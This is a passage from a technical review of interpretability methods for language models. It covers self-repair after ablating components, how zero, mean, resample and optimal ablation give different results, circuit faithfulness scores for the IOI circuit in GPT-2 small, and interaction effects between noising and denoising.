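Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, so that its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. They call it a relay if γ is positive, so that it passes the signal on.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B is an example. On true statements, its fitted values of own and γ are both about −0.40, so it lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.80 in the intact model, by 0.40 when the core signal is neutral, and by almost nothing when the signal is inverted. The neuron lowers the lead in both the intact and neutral models, but someone who compared only those two would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that it had started to raise the lead.

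The size of the effect varies considerably between models. When the core signal was fully inverted in Gemma-2-9B, a single later neuron restored 17% of what the inversion had removed from the verdict on true statements, and 25% on false ones. In Llama-3-8B, the corresponding neuron supplied less than 2% of the lead that remained on true statements.

Across the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core neurons, including MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. Before running any intervention, they used the weights alone to choose directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, although another way of choosing directions could give a very different ratio. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed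 the threshold for significance.

They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at +½ and −½. The predictions explained from 65% of the variance (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama). This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line, because other fits predicted the same doses more accurately. Connecting neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer holds for most directions.

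The slopes also reflect how the model is wired. The more closely a later component's input weights lined up with what the core neurons write, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This match predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the size of the slope.

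Normalisation contributed little to these results. Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron in each of three models and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. In half of their comparisons, rescaling would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction. This is compatible with the estimate of about 30% from ablating attention heads, because inverting a signal deletes nothing and can even make the residual stream longer. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters when a component is deleted, so standing opposition cannot fully explain self-repair in the older experiments.

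They also tested the idea on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified most of the relevant heads. They varied the signal in two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times as steep as the next.

Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, the curve straightened. Heads that the intervention could not reach showed no reliable slope.

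The main evidence comes from one task, judging statements true or false, with the verdict read at a single answer position. IOI provides evidence from a second task, but in a much older and smaller model. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds for other tasks, especially those where a model writes more than one word.

### Do dormant backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe the IOI backups differently, as dormant heads that an ablation activates, but their own measurements do not fit a literal reading of "dormant". The eight backups already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and their activity is also visible in the size of their outputs. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, and this separated backups from other heads with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

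But the same measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that compensation is always released opposition. As a group, the backups already supported the right answer and then supported it more, so they had no opposition to release.

The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because a negative slope shows only that a component's contribution rises as the core signal weakens, not that the component opposes anything. The following made-up components all have a slope of −1.

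| In the intact model, the component | Own | Contribution at dose +1 | Contribution at dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Already helps | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each component's contribution rises by 1 when the signal is removed, so Ahmad and colleagues would call all three counterweights. Only the one that opposes the answer is a counterweight in the ordinary sense. The seven IOI heads with negative slopes even include L10H0, a name mover that normally raises the score of the correct name.

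A perfectly dormant backup can also follow the law. Gong and colleagues use one in a proof in which the backup's contribution is (1 − q) times its activation, where q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. They consider only those two values, but if q fell gradually from 1 to 0, the contribution would rise in a straight line from zero. The dose experiments are therefore good evidence against a component that stays inactive until some threshold and then switches on, but they cannot rule out a backup that takes over gradually.

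It is more informative to compare each head's effect before and after ablating the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, measuring how far the logit difference falls when they patch a head with its output from a corrupted prompt. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 after the ablation, which is close to what people usually mean by a backup. L11H2 is also listed as a backup, but it lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after the ablation. Three other supposed backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same effect before and after.

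The table sets these changes beside the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured for the same heads.

| Head | Slope γ | Change in effect when the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −0.886 | +1.52, from harming to helping |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.127 | +0.60, from harming to helping |
| L10H2 (backup) | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 (backup) | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| L10H10 (backup) | −0.018 | At most 0.02 in either direction |
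| L10H6 (backup) | −0.012, not reliably different from zero | +0.10 |
| L10H1 (backup) | −0.004, not reliably different from zero | At most 0.02 in either direction |

The same three heads respond most in both studies, and in the same order. The results for the weaker heads match less closely. L9H0 is missing from the table because it runs in parallel with L9H6 and L9H9, so it does not receive their outputs and ablating them cannot change its own.

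The numbers are not directly comparable because the studies remove different things in different ways. Gong and colleagues normally replace the outputs of all three name movers with zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take replacement outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. Ahmad and colleagues change only two of the name movers and use prompts with the two names swapped.

The studies also measured different effects. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 is in the backups' direct effect, while the other two studies measured total effects. A backup could write the correct name more strongly without changing the answer much if a later head such as L11H10 suppressed what it added.

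The evidence for this one circuit points to a mixture of causes. L10H7 and L11H2 were working against the answer and stopped, while L10H2 was doing little and took on more. An auditor cannot tell from the size of the repair alone which of these has happened, but could find out by comparing each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. That comparison would also show whether the intact model was relying on the ablated component or already cancelling part of its effect.

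### Why would training produce this?

The repair from normalisation follows simply from dividing by the length of a vector. The repair by heads and neurons is harder to explain. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model in normal use never has its attention layers knocked out, so the ability to survive this looks like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, and it would reward a network for having spare components. But dropout is not necessary, because Chinchilla 7B compensates for lost layers even though its developers used neither dropout nor related methods that skip whole layers. Dropout could still make compensation stronger. Copy suppression is weaker in Pythia, which was trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, but Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in using separate matrices to read words in and to score them at the end, so the comparison cannot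 show which difference matters.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that if ordinary training occasionally breaks a component by accident, this would act as a kind of natural dropout, and training would favour networks that can tolerate it. They stress that this needs further research.

Rushing and Nanda prefer to explain repair as a side effect of how models build up an answer. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads might then be able to do the same task. The earliest one to detect that the task is undone does it, and probably leaves a signal that the task is finished. If a researcher ablates that head, the task remains undone, and a later head does it.

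An experiment on the IOI circuit gave some support for this. Feeding the backup heads directly with the residual stream that the name movers normally read caused the backups to begin copying names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually respond to it first.

They also looked for the "finished" signal by adding a head's own output back into its input. For L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, this reduced the head's direct effect, and the reduction grew as they scaled up the added output, as expected if the head stops contributing when its output is already present in its input. But other heads contributed more when their own output was added, so the signal cannot be universal.

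Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not repaired. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are part of a long chain of steps that would be hard to repeat across layers. They tentatively suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and others are too complicated to be worth doing more than once. If so, iterative inference would explain the backup name movers but not self-repair in general.

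The negative heads may exist for reasons unrelated to repair. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they keep a model from being overconfident. Once a model assigns a word a probability close to 1, raising that probability further barely lowers the loss when the word is right but greatly increases it when the word is wrong. They found that L10H7 reduces overconfidence in GPT-2 small, while most other heads increase it.

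Two other explanations are possible. Early heads may copy words from the text too readily, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and negative heads may form to reduce this copying. Or negative heads may correct a model's tendency to repeat the current word, which tends to arise when the model uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them. The second explanation cannot account for the negative heads in Pythia, which uses separate matrices, but it might explain why the strongest ones turned up in GPT-2 small and similar models.

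On any of these explanations, training would favour heads that counteract confident predictions, and removing the source of the confidence would cause self-repair. McDougall and colleagues propose testing these explanations by checking, in copies of a model saved during training, whether negative heads appear at the same time as the copying they suppress.

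## Why do zero, mean and resample ablation give different answers?

The vector that replaces an ablated component's output can affect the model more than losing the output does. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. They compared the usual replacements with the least harmful fixed vector they could find for each component. All of these replacements remove the same information, because none carries information about the prompt. For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the least harmful vector, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times.

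### What each replacement takes away

A component's output on a prompt x splits into two parts:

output on x = c + d(x)

A component's output on a prompt x can be written as c + d(x), where c is its average output over a reference set of prompts and d(x) is the part specific to x. Zero, mean and resample ablation differ in what later layers still receive.

| Method | What later layers receive |
|---|---|
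| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | c |
| Resample ablation with a donor prompt x′ | c + d(x′) |
| Added Gaussian noise | c + d(x) + noise |

Zero ablation removes the component's constant part c as well as its input-dependent part d(x). Zero is not necessarily a neutral value, so this can damage the model's output even if the component does nothing specific to the prompt. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, training has fitted the later weights to a residual stream that contains that vector, and removing it disrupts what those weights compute.

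What c includes depends on the reference set. Every IOI sentence stops where a name should come next, so an average over IOI sentences keeps a component's contribution to predicting a name. An average over ordinary web text would mostly lose that contribution. A commenter on a post by Miller and colleagues pointed out that "mean ablation" therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies a dataset.

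The mean can also be a vector that no input produces. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half, and a later neuron responds only to the amount above 4. The neuron's response is 0 or 2, which averages 1. Mean ablation sets the component to 3 on every prompt, which is below 4, so the neuron never responds. Pochinkov (2024) proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value instead.

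Resample ablation avoids this problem because the component does produce the replacement on the donor prompt. But the replacement also carries information from that prompt. Miller and colleagues saw this effect in Pythia-2.8B on prompts that ask whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead resample-ablated it using donor prompts about athletes who played a different sport, it was never right, because the replacements all favored a wrong answer.

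A single donor also makes the result noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 donors in Chinchilla 7B. Averaging the results from many donors still differs from mean ablation. In the example above, the neuron's average response over all donors is 1, but its response to the donors' average activation is 0.

Gaussian noise differs from the other methods because it is added to the original signal and doesn't replace it. Its best-known use is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. They added noise to the token vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the clean output of one group of components at a time to see which brought the answer back. Although the noise has three times the standard deviation found across ordinary tokens, it can still leave part of the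 subject's identity readable.

### Separating the loss from the side effects

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the harm from losing the component's information about the prompt, and spoofing, the harm from what the replacement adds. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as the wrong sports did. It may also conflict with the information from other components and put the later layers into a state they were not trained to handle.

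An auditor who wants to know how much the model needs a component's information is interested only in deletion. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over prompts x, of L(model on x with the component fixed at a, intact model on x)

L measures how far the ablated model's next-word predictions are from the intact model's. There is no formula for a*, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

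Replacing a component's output with the true optimal constant can never do more damage than zero, mean or random resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Random resample ablation uses a different constant each time, and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best one. Since none of these replacements depends on the prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing.

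They also compared each method with a more careful kind of resampling that gives every prompt a matched donor. For IOI, the donor is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so its output differs little except in the information about the names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of the damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-donor results |
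|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random donor | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched donor | 88.9% | 1 |

The rank correlation is some evidence for optimal ablation, because two quite different ways of avoiding spoofing rank the components similarly, while zero ablation ranks them rather differently. The low damage from optimal ablation is not evidence for it, because the method searches for the replacement value that does the least damage.

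Li and Janson found a similar pattern for whole circuits in GPT-2 small. For the IOI task, they used a search method to choose which connections to keep and ablated the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation came closer to the full model than the best circuit under any other method. Its error was 32% lower than with matched donors, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with random donors.

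Li and Janson also scored the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the search could lower this circuit's error by only 29% without adding connections. Under the other methods, it found smaller circuits with errors 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the hand-built circuit contains the right parts and that the older methods were mostly measuring spoofing. A sceptic could answer that the replacement vectors were fitted to make the circuit work, so the good score reflects both the circuit and those vectors.

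Li and Janson's test on facts is clearer evidence against Gaussian noise. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer to a set of factual prompts an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing the subject with an optimal constant (optimal ablation) lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise left more of the subject's information intact. Li and Janson then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. After noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average. After optimal ablation, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

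Noise therefore understated the effect of the important layers and overstated that of the unimportant ones. Li and Janson fitted the constant to maximise recovery when the layers were restored, which may account for some of the higher peak. But it also makes the near-zero recovery from the middle layers more convincing.

Optimal ablation does not solve self-repair. The search minimises the damage that remains after later layers have responded, so it may even pick a vector that triggers more compensation than the mean would.

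### The IOI circuit under other reasonable choices

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in a circuit experiment.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP layers, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or learned features |
| What to cut | A component's whole output (a node), one connection between two components (an edge), or a complete path from input to output |
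| What to put in | Zeros, a mean, another prompt's output, or noise |
| Where to cut | All token positions, or specific ones |
| Which direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean outputs in a corrupted run |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. To see how much these choices matter, they rescored the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had been reported to keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. Across the combinations of choices they tried, scores ranged from below 0%, where the isolated circuit favours the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

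The largest surprise came from ablating connections instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by mean-ablating the heads outside it. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including ones outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%. Those connections must on balance have been lowering the logit difference, and the published test had included their effect in the circuit's score.

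Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described by its connections should be tested by cutting connections, and that if the description includes token positions, the test should distinguish between positions too. For IOI, this stricter test gives a typical score well above 100%, so the circuit as described matches the model less closely than the 87% figure suggests.

For other choices they see no clearly correct option, but the score still moves:

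- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically reliable when they cut whole heads but not when they cut connections.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only where the circuit's description calls for it.
- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the reference set for the mean.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", scored higher than sentences that mention it second.

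The result of mean ablation also depends on how many prompts are averaged. Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the published 87%, possibly because the original code divided a larger number of prompts among the sentence templates. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them. Such a mean would then behave partly like a resampled donor, whereas with more prompts the traces average out and the replacement only removes information.

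A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a logit difference of 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues consider the second more natural, and it gave substantially higher scores.

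But the second method is fragile. If the full model gives the right name only a slightly higher score than the wrong one on some prompt, the denominator is tiny and the percentage becomes enormous. Some prompts gave percentages above 10,000%, and a few of these can dominate an average.

The spread between prompts is more worrying than either average. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model reasonably well on average because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. This matters to auditors because safety claims often concern rare prompts.

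Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model with only attention heads. In the original test, the circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, slightly more than the full model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at the token positions in its description, its score dropped sharply, so the original test had probably included useful computation at other positions.

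The other is a circuit for the sports question in Pythia-2.8B. Its discoverers tested it with mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original finding, which was about where the model recalls the sport. Ablating the circuit itself destroys the model's performance under either kind of ablation.

### A model whose mechanism is known

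Nobody can say for certain which score is right in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used models made with Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer.

At each position, one of these models computes the share of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Its working parts are the input, one MLP layer, one attention head and the output. The input connects directly to the head, which uses only the position of each character from this connection.

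Even with the same weights and prompts, whether this connection, which carries the characters' positions, counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation. The first character is always in position 1, the second in position 2, and so on, whatever the input. Resample ablation therefore replaces each position with an identical one, so the model's output does not change and the connection appears irrelevant. Zero ablation erases the positions, which makes the model fail, so the connection appears essential.

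This had already caused a misleading result. Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the model to grade three methods that search for circuits automatically. They took the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it, so they were penalized for leaving out a connection that their tests could not detect. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, although the answer consisted of connections. When Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

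They conclude that a set of prompts is not enough to define a circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the compiled model, the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. On IOI sentences, the researcher has to decide whether predicting that a name comes next is part of it. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to produce that prediction itself. Mean ablation over IOI sentences supplies the prediction from outside the circuit and tests only the choice between the names.

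These differences do not make circuits arbitrary. The commenter who asked for a named dataset also argued that a clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation, and Miller and colleagues replied that they had meant the same thing. A faithfulness score is incomplete unless its ablation method is reported with it.

### Ablations as doses

The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, which runs from +1 for a component's natural activation to −1 for its activation on the partner prompt, also offers a way to compare replacement values directly. Rearranging their formula gives the dose of any replacement value v:

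λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the component's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one.

Suppose a component outputs 4 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 3, and Δ is −2 for the first prompt and +2 for the partner.

| Value put in | Where it could come from | Dose on the first prompt | Dose on the partner |
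|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A donor like the first prompt | +1 | −1 |
| 3.5 | The mean of a set with three prompts like the first for each one like the partner | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | The mean of a balanced set | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A donor like the partner | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | Zero ablation | −3 | +3 |

Zero ablation does not remove the signal in this example. On the first prompt, it pushes the component well past the value that represents the opposite answer. On the partner prompt, it makes the signal three times as strong as normal, because 0 is further from 4 than 2 is. An auditor who tested only prompts like the partner could zero-ablate the component and see the model become more confident.

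Δ has opposite signs on the two prompts, so a fixed value that keeps some of the signal on one prompt reverses it by the same amount on the other. Only the midpoint removes the signal from both. To reverse the signal on both prompts, a researcher has to use a different value for each.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose that each standard ablation method gives to the neurons that carry true-or-false verdicts in their four chat models. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, where m is the midpoint. This is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, which it rarely is for specialised neurons.

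Mean ablation over a balanced set is neutral on average but not for every pair. If a component outputs 3.1 on one prompt and 2.9 on its partner, and its mean over the whole set is 3.5, the dose on the first prompt is +5. Replacing 3.1 with 3.5 is a small change in absolute terms but large compared with the 0.2 difference between the two outputs. Across the four models, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

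In resample ablation with a balanced set of donors, about half the donors have the same answer as the original prompt and give a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing. The other half have the opposite answer and give a dose near −1, which inverts the signal. The average dose is therefore near zero, although few individual runs have a dose near zero. If every dose were exactly +1 or −1, the variance would be 1, but Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48. If the donors come from unrelated text where the neuron is usually close to zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

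The dose matters for self-repair because later components respond roughly in proportion to it, at least between −1 and +1. Two studies that ablate the same component with different values can therefore report different amounts of compensation in the same model. An auditor can't simply convert one result into the other, because many of these doses lie outside the range where the response is roughly proportional.

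The formula for λ only changes the scale, so it holds for any single number that differs between two prompts. In practice, it needs a partner prompt, which is easy to construct for true and false statements but much harder for a behaviour with no obvious opposite. When there are more than two possible answers, the same replacement can also be a different dose for each later component.

### When the choice matters less

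Some findings are the same under zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both methods on circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods led to the same conclusions about how necessary and how task-specific these circuits are.

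For circuits made of individual neurons, the agreement was weaker but still strong, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for two ways of choosing the neurons. The conclusions also held, although some scores changed. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, one set of neuron circuits had a necessity score of 0.49 with zero ablation and 0.36 with mean ablation. This score is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

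Gong and colleagues searched for the backup heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using four replacements for a head's output: zeros, means, real outputs from other prompts, and random vectors with the same average and spread as the head's own outputs. The table gives each replacement's score for separating the eight known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Ranking heads by | Zero | Mean | Resample | Random vector |
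|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| How much that effect grows once the name movers are gone | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The second ranking is more stable, probably because it compares two measurements made with the same replacement. Any side effects of the replacement vector that do not depend on the name movers appear in both measurements and largely cancel. Gong and colleagues also used the same random vector for both measurements of a head, so chance differences between draws could not affect the comparison.

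Li and Subramani's necessity score has a similar safeguard, because it subtracts the damage from ablating random components in the same way. They also removed many components at once and recorded only whether the answer was right, so the choice of replacement was less likely to change the result. By contrast, the 87% for the IOI circuit is an absolute score on a continuous scale, with no correction for the side effects of ablation.

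### Which replacement to use

Zero ablation suits questions about removing a component entirely. If a developer deletes a head's weights, the head contributes zeros from then on, so zero ablation reproduces the edit. It is also the right choice for an auditor who wants a circuit to produce a behaviour from scratch, including whatever all the prompts have in common. It is a poor measure of how much a component's information about the prompt matters, because it removes c as well as d(x).

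Mean ablation is better for that purpose because it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and does not push the model towards one particular wrong answer. The auditor should state the reference set, make it large, and balance it between the possible answers. Random donors better show what happens when a component carries realistic but irrelevant information, provided the auditor averages over many of them.

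A matched donor gives the most precise test of whether a component carries one specific difference between prompts. Li and Janson consider it the best of the older methods when suitable prompt pairs exist. But each task needs its own pairs, and they may be impossible to construct for broad behaviours. The donor also shares most of its text with the original prompt, so it can pass on information that the ablation should have removed.

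Gaussian noise needs no matched prompts, but the results from GPT-2 XL suggest that it shows less clearly which components matter. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched prompts either, though the auditor has to fit a new constant vector for every component and task. If the behaviour suffers even with the least harmful constant, the model was using information about the prompt from that component, and the loss isn't due to a badly chosen replacement. A small loss is weaker evidence that the component doesn't matter, because other components may have compensated.

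Two replacements can be informative when they disagree. If zero ablation breaks a behaviour but mean ablation over the test prompts does not, the component's average output matters, and either its variation between prompts does not matter or other components can compensate for losing that variation. If resample ablation does much more harm than mean ablation, information from the donor prompts may be pushing the model towards wrong answers, and the auditor can check whether those answers would be correct for the donor prompts.

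## Does a component's measured effect hold when other components change?

An ablation measures a component's effect in one setting, with the rest of the model intact and running on the original prompt. Auditors often reuse the result in other settings. They add up the effects of several heads, predict what will happen when two heads change together, or assume that a head that had little effect when ablated alone will still have little effect after the next edit. These inferences are reliable only if a head's effect stays about the same when other components change.

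### Removing a real cause can change nothing

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea of causation behind ablation, that an effect would not have happened without its cause. In a standard counterexample, a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it alone. The bottle still breaks if only one of them throws, so by this test neither throw broke it.

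Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but without it Billy's would have, so the bottle again breaks even if we remove the real cause. Philosophers call this preemption. The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit have roughly this structure, since some of the backups contribute more when the name movers are removed.

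Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. A researcher who has found the name movers can ablate them and see which heads become important. With overdetermination, the researcher may have no known component to start from. Mueller gives the example of two neurons, one responding to geographical terms and the other to political ones, which both feed a neuron that predicts country names. If either input is enough to push that neuron close to its maximum, and every test prompt contains both kinds of term, ablating just one of them has little effect. Each neuron's effect would show up if it were ablated on prompts that contain only its kind of term.

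In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, each usually adds something measurable. But Mueller warns against dismissing the components that ablation misses as a small random loss. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation would then keep missing the same kinds.

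A component can also affect the next one in a chain without affecting the final output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. Mueller found a related gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit included a direction in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a list, but nothing that led into that direction, because the search kept only components that affected the final answer. Searching instead for components that affected that direction revealed a chain from detectors for single numbers to detectors for number sequences and then to detectors for increasing sequences.

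### What noising and denoising each find

Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, in which noising and denoising give different results, can be written as two small circuits. Heads A and B feed a third component, whose output is the model's score. Each head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the OR circuit, the score is 1 if either head outputs 1. In the AND circuit, the score is 1 only if both do. The last row adds a circuit that averages the two heads' outputs.

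| Circuit | Clean run | Clean run with A noised | Corrupted run with A denoised | Corrupted run | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noising misses A in the OR circuit, and denoising misses it in the AND circuit. The two agree only in the averaging circuit. Mueller therefore recommends counting a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

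Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits by noising and by denoising, then labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. On the IOI task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as expected of interchangeable parts, while the AND connections typically came from heads with different roles.

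The ADDER connections contributed considerably more to the output than the other two kinds, which supports Mueller's view that most effects in a network simply add. The labels are approximate, though. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the two circuits about the same size, but the share of each kind still depended heavily on the search method.

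### The interaction effect

Most components are neither pure ANDs nor pure ORs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on multiple mediators, measure where a component falls between these extremes by comparing four runs:

- **Clean:** the clean prompt, with nothing changed.
- **Noised:** the clean prompt, with the component's output from the corrupted prompt.
- **Denoised:** the corrupted prompt, with the component's output from the clean prompt.
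- **Corrupted:** the corrupted prompt, with nothing changed.

Using each name for the logit difference in that run:

noising effect = clean − noised

pure effect = denoised − corrupted

The pure effect is what denoising measures. It is "pure" in the sense that the component's output is the only clean thing put into an otherwise corrupted run. The noising effect measures the same change in the component's output while the rest of the model works on the clean prompt. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect:

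interaction effect = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

noising effect = pure effect + interaction effect

The last line shows that a noising experiment always includes the interaction, whether or not the researcher measures it. Because the line is true by definition, it can't show that the pure effect is the component's real importance and the interaction is an error. In the toy circuits, the interaction is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for the average.

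The name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small shows how large the interaction can be. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in which the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names. L9H9's pure effect, measured while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted sentence, is 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction effect is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294, about a ninth of the pure effect.

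### Why more careful patching doesn't remove it

L9H9 adds its output to a residual stream that already contains the outputs of layers 0 to 8, and the other 11 heads in layer 9 add theirs at the same time. These other outputs reach later layers without passing through L9H9, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call them the component's bypass. Every head and MLP layer has one, because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it.

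When a researcher patches L9H9, the bypass still runs on the original prompt, and later layers receive the sum of the patched output and the bypass output. The attention, neurons and normalisation in these layers are nonlinear, so their response to one part of the sum depends on the other.

A simple formula shows what controls the size of the interaction. Suppose the component contributes m, the bypass contributes b, and the model's score is

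score = m + b + k × m × b

If the component's contribution differs by Δm between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the bypass's by Δb, putting the four runs into the definition gives

interaction effect = k × Δm × Δb

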